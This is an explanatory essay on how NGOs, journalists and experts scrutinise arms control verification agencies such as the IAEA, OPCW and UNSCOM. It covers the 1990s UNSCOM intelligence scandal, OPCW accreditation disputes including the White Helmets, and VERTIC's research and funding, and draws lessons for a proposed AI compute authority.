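# How civil society and independent experts scrutinise arms control verification agencies, and what an AI compute authority could learn from it

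## What can go wrong inside a verification agency, and who outside could notice?

States cannot easily see whether their neighbours have given up banned weapons, so several arms control treaties rely on a verification agency, an international body that gathers and assesses evidence on whether members comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, applies safeguards, which are measures to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, monitors the chemical industry and investigates alleged chemical attacks. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, although its treaty has not yet entered into force.

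Governments set up verification agencies, pay for them and sit on their boards. Some members of civil society (non-governmental organisations, universities, think tanks, journalists and victims' groups) act as outside watchdogs, checking an agency's own conduct or findings. An AI compute authority would also need outside scrutiny. This proposed international agency would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for, and its records would hold military, commercial and personal secrets.

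### From declaration to decision

Verification usually starts with a state declaring its nuclear material, or its chemical stocks and factories. Inspectors then visit, count, take samples and install cameras to check whether the declaration is accurate. The CTBTO is the exception, since its sensors cover the whole globe, including states that have declared nothing or haven't signed the treaty. The inspectors are part of the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, who work under a director-general and swear to serve the organisation, not their home country.

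The secretariat compares what inspectors found with what the state declared and with other information, which can include satellite images, public sources and intelligence from member governments. *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) gives the example of Israeli material on Iran's past nuclear work, which the IAEA's staff felt obliged to examine. When something does not fit, officials first decide among themselves how seriously to take it and whether to alert the director-general, and no outsider sees them do this.

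A finding that survives goes to the governing council, the smaller group of member states that directs the agency between full conferences. The IAEA's has 35 members and the OPCW's 41. The council decides whether the state has broken its obligations, and because its members are governments, politics openly affects the decision. India, which never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, began voting against Iran at the IAEA in 2005. Findlay notes that Indian analysts linked the change to a nuclear agreement India wanted from the United States. Councils can do little to an offender beyond suspending its rights. Serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. The Security Council sometimes returns the problem to the secretariat with a demand for more inspection.

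Agencies also differ in who can start an unusual inspection. The IAEA's secretariat can seek one without asking its council. At the OPCW, a member state has to demand it, and the inspection then goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Anyone who wants to know why an inspection never happened therefore has to ask the secretariat at the IAEA and member states at the OPCW.

### How it fails, and what shows

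The most obvious failure is to miss a violation. David Kay, who worked for the IAEA and then led nuclear inspections in Iraq, described one in a Frontline interview, *David Kay*. For ten years, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year and looked at three sites 300 yards apart, among more than 200 other buildings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Kay's teams uncovered a weapons programme on which he estimated Iraq had spent over $10 billion in the 1980s. Anyone who can buy overhead photographs can compare the buildings in them with those the inspectors are known to have visited. But the photographs don't show what goes on inside, so proof may not emerge until there is a war or a defection.

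Outsiders have more evidence to examine when an agency makes a wrong accusation, because the agency has to present a case. The accused state can defend itself in the governing council and has a strong reason to publish its defence, and outside scientists can test any measurements that the agency releases. But guilty states publish defences too, so a defence alone doesn't show that the accusation is wrong.

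Outsiders would be most likely to notice selective inspection, where inspectors go easy on some states or sites, in the inspection statistics. Van Ham (2014), in *Transnational Governance and Democratic Legitimacy*, quotes an OPCW tally of 5,035 inspections in 86 member states between April 1997 and January 2013. That total shows how active inspectors were overall, but to judge whether they were avoiding any state, an outsider would need the count for each country and the number of sites there that were open to inspection. Even then, an uneven count might only mean that some plants were riskier than others.

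Political pressure tends to show in the timing of events, such as a postponed visit or a director's early departure. These events can also have innocent explanations, so they are seldom more than a reason to ask questions. Agencies also promise to protect the industrial and military secrets they collect. Outsiders can notice a leak when a secret appears in a newspaper or a competitor's product, but they may never learn of one that passes quietly to a foreign government.

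The remaining risk is that an agency ends up working for one state's intelligence service, knowingly or not. Outsiders can look at who lends the staff, who supplies the equipment and who gets the raw data first. In the one case that became public in detail, those facts gave grounds for suspicion, but insiders provided the proof.

### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq hid much of what it had, so UNSCOM took up methods normally used by intelligence services. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who became one of its chief inspectors, said in the Frontline interview *What UNSCOM Achieved* that the United Nations had nobody who could read photographs from an American U-2 spy plane. People with that skill worked for governments, mostly in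 intelligence, so UNSCOM had to borrow them. Ritter thought this acceptable as long as they took orders only from UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus. In the Frontline documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999), Kay called it "a bargain with the devil", because intelligence agencies would sooner or later use the access for their own missions.

In February 1996 UNSCOM also began to borrow eavesdropping equipment. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, reported that the United States had supplied scanners with which inspectors in Baghdad listened to the radio and telephone traffic of the units hiding Iraq's weapons. Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an intercept that helped to find a missile part might also help somebody find him. Ritter told Lynch that his team discarded anything about Hussein's personal safety, and that UNSCOM ran the system until the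 spring of 1998. He said that Washington then pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping, took over the operation, and had not briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned that August. Ritter also told Vest and Madsen (1999) that after the takeover only non-American staff with US security clearances could take part. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, denied handing anything over.

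When Ritter resigned, he complained about too little support for inspections from Washington and the Security Council, not about spying. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* broke the spying story on 6 January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the reports drew on sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. In a statement the same day, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman said that Annan had only rumours and no evidence, that Butler had denied the charge to him, and that overseeing UNSCOM was in any case the Security Council's job.

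The Clinton administration then confirmed much of it. It said that the United States had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic, and that UN resolutions called on members to give such help. According to Arms Control Today, officials also acknowledged that the United States had passed on the material relevant to disarmament and kept other material. They defended this by saying that Iraq had put the same people in charge of guarding the weapons and the regime.

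A second, more serious operation came to light on 2 March. UNSCOM wanted to watch live pictures in Baghdad from its cameras at Iraqi sites, so American technicians built a relay system in 1996. According to the *Washington Post*, as summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders, without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes outside its mandate. The *Post*'s sources were unnamed US officials. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly, while Annan, Butler and Ekeus said they had known nothing about it. Ekeus later told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown a fatal lack of judgment.

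Other charges have less evidence behind them. Ritter believed that his team's findings had guided the December bombing, because bombs hit the sleeping quarters at a barracks that, he said, only his inspectors had discovered. Butler doubted this because the Pentagon had so many other sources. In his forthcoming book, Ritter also wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, and suggested that they might have organised the coup attempt. CBS News, citing the *New York Times*, reported that he did not offer proof for all his claims. He also had a grievance, since by his own account he began to talk about intelligence operations only after officials let it be known that the FBI was investigating him for espionage.

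Butler announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term. In late March a Security Council panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and in December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new body. The Council took no action against the United States, which could have vetoed any such action.

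Kay and the former White House adviser Richard Haass both told Frontline that Ritter's disclosures had helped to end UNSCOM, and so had helped Saddam Hussein. The disclosures were probably not the main cause, because Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before anyone published anything about intercepts. They probably did make it harder for inspectors to return, since Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition and now had a better argument.

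Iraq had for years called the inspectors spies in order to get rid of them, and the accusation was partly true. Reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* established in 1999 that spying had taken place. But the media-criticism group FAIR found that by September 2002 both papers were describing the spying as something Iraq alleged, without mentioning their own earlier reporting.

### Who can do anything about it

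Whether the press held UNSCOM to account depends on what accountability means. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines it as some actors having the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability therefore requires standards, sanctions and enough information to judge. Both sides must also accept the standards and the judge's right to apply them, so a government that bombs another to punish it is not holding it accountable in this sense.

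Outsiders can often identify the standards an agency should meet and find out whether it has met them, but they have few ways to impose sanctions. Treaty texts are public, and anyone can quote them at an agency that has strayed. Information is harder to get, but reporters got it in 1999. Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability, and four of them require formal power: superiors dismiss, member states supervise, funders withhold money and courts punish. A fifth works through investors and consumers, which a treaty agency does not have. An outside watchdog can use only the remaining two, the judgment of peer organisations and public reputation, and both depend on other people caring.

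In UNSCOM's case, the Security Council had the right to punish, and the state that had done the spying held a permanent seat on it. UNSCOM had supervisors, but one of them had its own uses for the inspections. This fits rather well with Grant and Keohane's general point that international organisations are more tightly controlled than their critics suppose, but mainly by powerful states.

Watchdogs can also make mistakes, and few of them answer to anyone beyond their donors and members. In 1995 Greenpeace alleged that the Brent Spar, an oil installation Shell planned to dump at sea, held 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this was a great overestimate, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure.

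If outsiders cannot punish an agency, their use lies in alerting those who can. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees government departments, and political scientists still use the distinction. In a "police patrol", the overseer looks for trouble, which is slow and expensive. With a "fire alarm", the overseer waits for third parties to complain and then responds. Alarms take almost no time or money from the overseer, and officials who expect one may behave better. For a verification agency, the patrol is the governing council reading reports and reviewing budgets. The council's forty or so diplomats cannot recheck the samples, so a scientist or former inspector who goes public may tell them something the reports left out.

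*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews later work that found two weaknesses in relying on outsiders to raise the alarm. People complain when an agency denies them something but keep quiet when it grants them something they did not deserve. And a complainer with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. Both weaknesses also apply to arms control verification. A state that inspectors accuse will protest loudly whether or not the accusation is right, but a state whose violation they missed will say nothing. Complaints about false accusations therefore arrive unprompted, while a missed violation stays hidden unless a rival government, a defector or an independent analyst exposes it. Cameron and Gordon add that an alarm from a self-interested party can still inform people if they can check it with almost no effort. Outsiders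 could not check Iraq's complaint about spies because they could not open up the relay equipment.

Investigation of this kind is common in arms control, but most of it targets states. Van Ham observes that governments have drawn companies, researchers and campaigners into weapons control largely because their policies would not work without this help, and that hardly anyone has asked about democratic legitimacy. A group that spots an undeclared enrichment plant in a satellite photograph has caught a state, but it learns about the IAEA only if it also finds out, for example, whether the inspectors knew of the plant, or had asked to visit and been refused. Kay's complaint about Iraq was a rarer case of scrutinising the inspectors, because it concerned what they had failed to look at.

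## How far are outsiders let into treaty meetings?

Outsiders can scrutinise a verification agency by attending its members' meetings. The OPCW's 193 member states meet in The Hague each November for the Conference of the States Parties. Outsiders can get into the conference with some effort, but they have no regular access to the OPCW's governing body, the Executive Council.

An "observer" at these meetings is usually a government that hasn't joined the treaty. The OPCW conference of November 2025 had two, Israel and South Sudan. Israel had signed the convention without ratifying it. South Sudan had not signed, so it could attend only after the members adopted a one-sentence decision, the OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Signatory States at the Thirtieth Session* (2025). According to the OPCW's *Practical Information for Delegates* (2025), observer governments got four seats each,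 the same number as members, with two of them at a desk with a microphone. Both governments spoke in the general debate, and Israel also used a right of reply. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are admitted under a separate rule and play a much smaller part.

### How a group gets in

Rule 33 of the conference's rules of procedure lets NGO representatives attend plenary sessions, where all the members meet, on terms that the members approve. The members adopted those terms in April 2013. The *Joint Statement on the Role of NGOs in Advancing the CWC* (2023), from the CWC Coalition, an umbrella body for NGOs that follow the convention, summarises them as two conditions. A group's work must be demonstrably relevant to the convention, and either the members must have approved the group before or the General Committee must recommend it. The General Committee, which manages the conference's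 agenda, consists of government delegates from each region of the world.

Groups have to apply every year to attend. According to the OPCW's *Non-Governmental Organisations* page, groups applying for the 2025 conference had to submit a form by 3 August, with evidence that they had worked on the convention in the previous 12 months. Each group could name up to five people.

*Consultations on Engagement with Civil Society* (Brenes Castro and Schieb, 2024), by the Costa Rican and German ambassadors who led talks on reforming the system, describes the next steps. The secretariat checks that the form is complete and that the group exists. It then gives the General Committee three lists: groups that got in before, newcomers, and groups the committee has turned down before. The committee vets the groups, and the secretariat tells each one the result without giving reasons.

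The two ambassadors point out that vetting every group every year seems to conflict with the 2013 terms. Those terms ask the secretariat to list groups that the members have not yet approved, which implies that an approved group needn't be vetted again. Because vetting is annual, a group that annoys a government at one conference can lose its place at the next, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it says.

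The committee doesn't seem to apply the relevance test very strictly. The OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Governmental Organisations at the Thirtieth Session* (2025) lists the groups approved for 2025, with their descriptions of themselves. The Africa Climate and Environment Foundation was approved although it wrote that its direct activities on chemical weapons "remain in development". So was a Nepal-Pakistan Youth Council, whose entry describes it as an initiative of Pakistan's embassy in Kathmandu, which seems at odds with being a non-governmental organisation. When the committee rejects a group that clearly works on chemical weapons, irrelevance is probably not the reason.

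### What a badge allows

At the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, accredited groups may attend unclassified plenary sessions but cannot vote. They can hold side events, put up exhibitions, and submit written statements for the OPCW's website. They also share one hour to speak from the podium, and the CWC Coalition coordinates the list of speakers. Eleven groups spoke in November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), so each had less than six minutes on average. They included the American Public Health Association, a group for victims of the gas attack on the Iranian town of Sardasht, and VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification.

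Anyone can watch the conference on a public webcast without applying. The badge mainly adds the chance to speak and to meet delegates, but governments have already done much of their negotiating by the time the conference opens. Alexander Ghionis, a researcher at the Harvard Sussex Program, made this point to delegates when he presented *The OPCW and civil society* in November 2023. He called NGO participation "symbolic rather than substantive".

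The larger limit is that the Executive Council, which hears from the inspectors throughout the year, does most of the checking, rather than the conference. Brenes Castro and Schieb write that, apart from the yearly conference, civil society has no regular structured contact with the secretariat or the member states. They describe contact with the governing bodies between conferences as "very limited".

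Outsiders can read a fair amount about the council's work after it meets. Researchers outside the organisation keep a catalogue, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, which held 2,398 records in November 2026. These include a 14-page report on the council's session of 6 to 9 October 2026 and the director-general's 157th progress report on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons.

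But the reports can lack the detail a watchdog would want. In its report on a March 2026 council session, the OPCW (2026) recorded that the secretariat had updated the council on its verification of weapons destruction, and that the presentations were on the organisation's external server. The report did not summarise the presentations, so someone who reads only the report cannot learn what the inspectors told the council.

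Secretariat staff are hard to reach in other ways too. In his *NGO Statement on Civil Society Participation and Transparency* (2024), Paul Walker, who chairs the CWC Coalition, complained to the 2024 conference that very few senior officials, if any, would speak in public when NGOs invited them. He also asked why the secretariat's training events, more than 100 a year around the world, could not include an hour or two with local academics and journalists.

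### From a dozen people to 132 organisations

In the years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, ten to fifteen NGO representatives came to each annual conference. Walker blames "considerable discriminatory practices" for the low number. Those who came had little to do. Guthrie (2007) recalled in *NGO Participation in meetings of global arms control treaties* that NGOs had no way to address the convention's first review conference, a special session members hold about every five years. NGOs met at the Peace Palace instead, and some delegates did not have time to travel there and back.

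Several NGOs founded the CWC Coalition in 2009, and in 2013 NGOs spoke in a plenary session for the first time, at the third review conference. By 2024, Walker estimated that 100 to 150 people from NGOs were attending annual meetings. The OPCW counted 132 organisations at the November 2025 meeting, but this is also the number that members had approved on the opening day, so it may include groups that never attended. Even so, attendance has grown roughly tenfold.

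The growth has been uneven across countries. Ghionis found that more than half of all the groups accredited since 1997 came from six countries: Iraq, the United States, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and Iran. Iraq and Iran are on the list largely because survivors of the 1980s gas attacks and their families run many of the groups. Few groups come from Latin America or Eastern Europe, and none of the 50 replies to the secretariat's February 2024 survey of civil society came from either region. Part of the imbalance comes from the difficulty of attending rather than from vetting. Travel to The Hague is expensive, many applicants need visas, and the OPCW can pay only part of the costs for some groups from poorer countries.

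Higher NGO attendance doesn't mean that more people are checking the OPCW. Judging by their names and entries, most of the 132 NGOs are victims' associations, youth groups, and environmental or development charities. They have good reasons to attend, but they come to talk to governments or to get help for survivors. Only a minority, such as VERTIC, the Harvard Sussex Program and the Stimson Center, do research that would equip them to notice when an inspection has gone wrong.

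The NGOs are also not entirely independent of the governments in the room. Walker thanked many member states for supporting the Coalition, above all the foreign ministries of Canada, Germany and Norway. This support is openly acknowledged, and far fewer people could come without it. But it means that the Coalition, which coordinates the hour of speeches, relies to some extent on three of the OPCW's members, and governments that dislike those three have probably noticed.

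### Other treaties gave NGOs the floor earlier

The OPCW let NGOs speak later than meetings of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), where NGOs were given a slot in the 1990s. The table combines the OPCW's present practice with a 2007 comparison by Guthrie, who had attended meetings of all three treaties as an NGO participant.

| Treaty | NGOs first spoke | How they speak | Side events |
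|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 1996 | Members suspend the plenary and hear six to twelve statements of 5 to 8 minutes (2007) | In the same building, often with over 100 government participants (2007) |
| NPT | 1997 | Members set aside a session; at the first, NGOs gave nine joint statements, one for each theme | In the same building (2007) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 2013 | Groups share one hour; eleven spoke in 2025 | Outside the conference centre in 2007; now part of the conference |

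The venue explains some of the difference. The NPT and the BWC met on United Nations premises, where NGOs could book a room and delegates could drop in at lunchtime. In The Hague in 2007, NGOs apparently could not book rooms in the conference centre, so delegates who went to a side event had to leave the building and then queue for security again. The type of weapon also matters. Guthrie noted that nuclear meetings attract mostly campaigners, while meetings on chemical and biological weapons attract more researchers.

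In one respect, the OPCW has since moved ahead of the BWC practice Guthrie described. BWC members stopped their formal meeting to listen to NGOs, whereas the OPCW now hears them in the plenary itself. Its official report also lists the groups that spoke.

BWC papers are fairly open to the public. In 2026 anyone could download successive drafts of a report that the treaty's members were negotiating, as Guthrie's project, CBW Events, reported. Guthrie has also written reports from every BWC meeting open to NGOs since 2006, including Guthrie (2026), so people who can't travel to Geneva can still follow the talks.

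Treaty meetings tend to close to outsiders once bargaining begins. At a BWC meeting in 2025, Belgium objected to extra consultations because its experts had already gone home. The chair suggested that the experts follow on the UN's web channel. Guthrie reported that Russia blocked this, arguing that the consultations were informal.

Access to these meetings is weak evidence of access to inspectors. The BWC has no verification agency, and the NPT's review meetings are separate from those of the IAEA, which carries out the inspections. An NGO can follow an NPT conference closely without learning anything about how the IAEA reached a finding.

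### The White Helmets

The best-known group that the OPCW's members have turned away is the White Helmets, Syrian volunteers who rescued people from bombed buildings during the civil war. By their own account, they responded to more than 50 chemical attacks. They gave the OPCW more than 100 samples, along with photographs, and many of their rescue workers testified to its investigators. Few applicants can have had a better claim to be relevant to the convention, but the members refused them accreditation for the 2021 conference.

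The White Helmets blamed Russia and the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad, and called the refusal "a purely political act". The OPCW does not publish the names of objecting states, so outsiders cannot confirm which ones objected. Assad's government had a motive, since the samples might help to convict it. The OPCW's members had suspended Syria's voting rights over chemical weapons in April of that year, so if the White Helmets are right, a government without a vote can still help to shut out the people who collected the evidence.

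After the refusal, inspectors could still accept samples from the White Helmets and interview their staff, but the group lost the chance to answer its critics in front of the delegates. Russia and Syria, which the White Helmets said were spending heavily on campaigns to misrepresent the facts, could both speak at the meeting.

Other groups have had the same experience. The CWC Coalition complained in 2023 that the General Committee had routinely rejected several relevant organisations for years, and that nobody would tell them why. In November 2024 Walker counted more than a dozen that were still excluded, and said no NGO from Syria or Israel had ever been admitted. Assad fell the following month, and the 2025 list of admitted NGOs includes a Syrian Environment Protection Society. The White Helmets are not on it, though they may not have applied.

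Canada (2021), speaking for 54 states, accused "a very small minority" of OPCW members of blocking NGOs with a proven record. A year later 49 states repeated the complaint in the *Joint Statement Concerning Accreditation of Non-Governmental Organisations*, and added that the blocking was political. Almost all of the 49 were European or Latin American, joined by the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Three quarters of the membership did not sign, including India, Japan, South Korea and every African member.

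### The right to say no

Governments that object to an NGO say they have a sovereign right to do so, because the conference is a meeting of states, which have to live with its decisions. In their view, each state can refuse to meet with a group it regards as hostile, and no rule obliges it to give its name or its reasons. Some also argue that an objection needs no explanation, because it already implies that the group's work is not relevant to the convention.

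The legal part of this case is stronger than the NGOs acknowledge. The CWC Coalition says the committee cannot reject an eligible group merely for its opinions. But according to the Coalition's own summary, a new applicant becomes eligible only if the committee recommends it, and the summary doesn't list any circumstances in which the committee must do so. Brenes Castro and Schieb, who wanted reform, also described the right to object as important. Governments also have some reason to wonder who is behind an application, as the youth council from the embassy in Kathmandu shows.

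The claim that an objection is self-explanatory is much weaker. It would make any group irrelevant as soon as somebody objected, which would reduce the relevance test to a formality. It also conflicts with the case of the White Helmets, whose evidence the OPCW's own investigators used. During the reform talks, several states argued that an NGO's absence affects every member, so every member should know who excluded it and why.

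At present, even governments may not find out who objected to an outside group attending, or why. Some states object in a formal note or an email to the secretariat, and others pass their objection through the committee's regional vice-chairs. The minutes do not always record the objector's name or reasons.

### What the reform talks changed

Germany proposed talks about civil society in July 2023, shortly after a review conference discussed the subject. It led them first with Ecuador and then, from the beginning of 2024, with Costa Rica. The talks ran for ten rounds between September 2023 and November 2024, five of which dealt with accreditation. The organisers promised not to change the 2013 terms and proposed only three changes to how the members apply them.

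The members agreed on a timetable. Until then the committee had no deadline and sometimes decided only a week before the conference, so a group could be approved too late for its people to get visas. Under the new timetable, applications close 16 weeks before the conference, governments get at least six weeks to look at the list, and the committee finishes at least eight weeks before the opening. The secretariat then has two days to tell the applicants. The OPCW seems to have kept to most of this in 2025. Its application deadline of 3 August was 16 weeks and a day before the conference opened, and it told applicants to expect answers by late September or early October.

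The other two changes failed. One would have set out how states report their objections. The other would have replaced the yearly vetting of approved groups with a review every five years, or every three as a compromise, though any state could still have objected at any time. By 30 October 2024 both had broad support, though some delegations wanted to consult their capitals. On 1 November the organisers circulated the text under a "silence procedure", meaning it would pass unless someone objected within five days. Two states sent counterproposals on both points, which blocked both changes.

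Brenes Castro and Schieb do not name the two states. Russia and Syria are plausible candidates after the White Helmets affair, but this is only a guess, because others had also argued in the talks for keeping names and reasons private.

The blocked proposals were mild. In the version the two ambassadors later recommended in their own names, states would tell one another who had objected and why, but could cite security to withhold the reason, and rejected NGOs would still be told nothing. The ambassadors thought NGOs should be entitled to reasons, but concluded that this needed more discussion and that current practice should continue in the meantime. A year later, Roul and Sharma (2025), in *NGO Statement on Improving Interactions between Civil Society and the OPCW*, told the conference that the system was still open to political considerations and still kept out credible groups.

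### A different Syria in November 2026

The next conference met from 23 to 27 November 2026. Syria attended with its vote restored, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) had reported in July. Raed al-Saleh, the minister for emergencies and disaster management, led its delegation. He had headed the White Helmets until he joined Syria's new government in 2025. He addressed the conference on its opening day and, according to Knesawi's *Bakan El-Salih* (2026), called the destruction of the first chemical missile left from Assad's stocks a historic turning point. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* (2026) reported that the delegation also wanted a roadmap for destroying the rest.

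Survivors of the attacks also came to The Hague. Ahmad (2026), in *Survivors of deposed regime's chemical attacks participate in OPCW meetings*, wrote for Syria's state news agency that they were attending the Executive Council, but the meeting that opened that day was the conference. On 24 November the Syrian mission held a side event about what remains of Assad's chemical weapons and about help for the victims. Hadawe (2026), in *Syria discusses addressing ousted regime's chemical weapons legacy at OPCW event*, reported that Al-Saleh's delegation took part, along with the Syrian American Medical Society and the victims' campaign Do Not Suffocate the Truth.

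Al-Saleh got into the hall because his side had won the war, not because the OPCW's members had changed their position on who may object to an NGO. The victims' campaign appeared at a government-hosted event. Such access is useful, but it depends on the host government's goodwill. A Syrian group that wanted to criticise the new authorities, or the OPCW's dealings with them, could not count on the same invitation.

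Sudan attended the same conference while facing allegations that chemical weapons had been used there. Its delegation said that a national committee had begun to verify the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), which carried a report from Sudan's state news agency. Under the rules as they stood in 2025, Sudan could object to any Sudanese group that applied to attend and dispute its account, and the group would never be officially told which state had kept it out.

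## What do specialist organisations such as VERTIC do?

The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), one of the NGOs that spoke at the OPCW's 2025 conference, has specialised in verification since 1986 and had 13 staff in October 2024. According to Findlay (2000), in *Verifiability of the CTBT*, its founders wanted to address one question, whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. (Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC at the time, also wrote the 2020 study of how international organisations handle compliance.) Other private scientists were working on the same question. In September 1987 an American team and Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions in the area around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk to see how well nearby seismic stations detected them.

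China exploded a nuclear device underground at 3 a.m. British time on 5 October 1993, and within three hours VERTIC had announced the test, its location and a range for its size. VERTIC's *Science* (2019), by its then director Andreas Persbo, describes the method. An American earthquake centre sent VERTIC a bulletin every half hour, a program searched it for events at the Chinese test site, and the computer sounded an air-raid siren when it found one. Two researchers combined the bulletins with commercial satellite images and showed that public data could reveal explosions above a few kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) at known test sites. A state that wanted to cheat would presumably choose a smaller explosion or a new site.

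### From research to legal drafting

VERTIC now spends most of its time helping treaties to work. Its *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2024) describes more than 20 projects in the year to 31 October 2024. About two thirds of project income was for research on verification and monitoring. In one long-running study of North Korea, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California collect public evidence about the country's nuclear plants. VERTIC puts their figures into software from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory to estimate how much bomb material North Korea has made. The Royal United Services Institute in London then uses the estimates to work out what inspectors should check first.

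Most of the remaining project income paid for legal work. Arms control treaties generally require members to ban the weapons in national law, and small governments may have nobody who can draft the legislation. In 2023–24 VERTIC ran a drafting workshop in Sierra Leone, analysed Laos's law on nuclear safeguards and helped Guinea with its own. It also trains officials, and fifteen people from six countries came to a week-long course in Bangkok on writing laws against biological weapons.

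VERTIC also advises governments before they negotiate. In 2006 it held talks with the British defence ministry and Norway's radiation protection authority. Early the next year it hosted the workshop that led to the two countries' exercises in verifying the dismantling of warheads.

VERTIC's journal, *Trust & Verify*, is the part of its work closest to a watchdog's. According to VERTIC's *Thirty years of Trust & Verify* (2019), the journal began in June 1989 because the field had no regular bulletin on verification alone. It reached issue 176 in July 2025. In 2023–24 VERTIC's staff wrote in it about topics including the IAEA's decision to stop drawing safeguards conclusions for some member states. None of the projects in VERTIC's report for that year aimed to assess how well the IAEA or the OPCW was doing its job.

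### When VERTIC assessed an agency

In 2000, VERTIC brought together 14 experts from 11 countries to assess the sensor network that the CTBTO was building. The US Senate had voted against the test-ban treaty the year before, partly because of doubts about verification. The experts drafted their report by email from August, met once, and agreed the text less than two weeks before the US presidential election. They found a high probability that the world's combined monitoring resources would detect, locate and identify a suspicious event, and were confident about detecting explosions down to 1 kiloton in any environment. They also concluded that even an experienced nuclear power would struggle to muffle a test in secret by setting it off in an underground cavity.

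The commission included a Cambridge scientist from outside the field, proposed by the Royal Society, to audit its proceedings. But some of its members came from the CTBTO's secretariat, so agency staff helped to assess their own system. Findlay, who chaired the commission, then described its report in print as "sober, balanced, independent". He was also on good terms with the agency and, according to the CTBTO, had spoken in April 2000 on a panel that the secretariat convened to discuss the treaty's achievements.

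The report was aimed mainly at Washington and gave the secretariat little to respond to. It asked governments for money and political support, and called for more research and more data exchange between the agency's network and outside sources. It got some attention from specialists. *A new look at the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT)*, a study from the Dutch Clingendael Institute, gave it a section of its own alongside the official American review.

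In its next large assessment, from 2012 to 2015, VERTIC examined whether the IAEA could one day verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons. The project involved 58 researchers from five governments and one intergovernmental organisation. VERTIC found that the IAEA had excellent basic knowledge, but that most of it was held by staff from nuclear-armed states, so the agency would lose it if it recruited badly. VERTIC thought the IAEA capable of the job, but the agency also needed states' support to take it on. States without nuclear weapons liked the idea, while nuclear-armed states either opposed it or said nothing.

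VERTIC has also published smaller studies of the OPCW. A reading list from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium includes articles on 21 years of inspector training and on what the OPCW could learn from the IAEA about chemical security. Such studies are useful to an agency that wants to improve. But VERTIC did not accuse an agency of misconduct or a false finding in any of these cases, which the agency would have had to answer in public.

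### Who pays VERTIC

VERTIC's income in the year to October 2024 was £1,726,539, which its accounts divide as follows.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministries | £1,282,600 | 74% |
| Institutes | £167,056 | 10% |
| Others | £126,916 | 7% |
| Legal institutions | £116,035 | 7% |
| European Commission | £33,932 | 2% |

Governments probably provide more than the 76% of VERTIC's funding that comes from ministries and the Commission, because some of its partner institutes pass on government money as subcontracts. The accounts don't give a total for each donor, but they list the US State Department as the funder of 11 projects, far more than any other donor. Britain, Canada and Norway funded others. Very little of the money comes from the verification agencies.

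Donors had tied 93% of VERTIC's income to particular projects, which left £126,916 for it to spend as it liked, down from £391,900 the year before. VERTIC would have to pay for an investigation that no government wanted from this money or from savings. It could afford one, since it held £1.1 million in unrestricted funds, almost four times the minimum it thinks prudent. But it also has to cover its running costs, and its trustees call the shortage of money for these a chronic problem. They wanted more non-government donors but said the staff had no time to look for them.

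Private money used to matter more in this field. Three American foundations, along with the German and British governments, helped to pay for the 2000 commission. One of the foundations, the John Merck Fund (2000), gave VERTIC a grant to monitor, assess and report on the building of the test-ban verification system. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced that it was leaving the field, and its support ended over the next two years. No project description in VERTIC's 2024 report names a private foundation as the funder.

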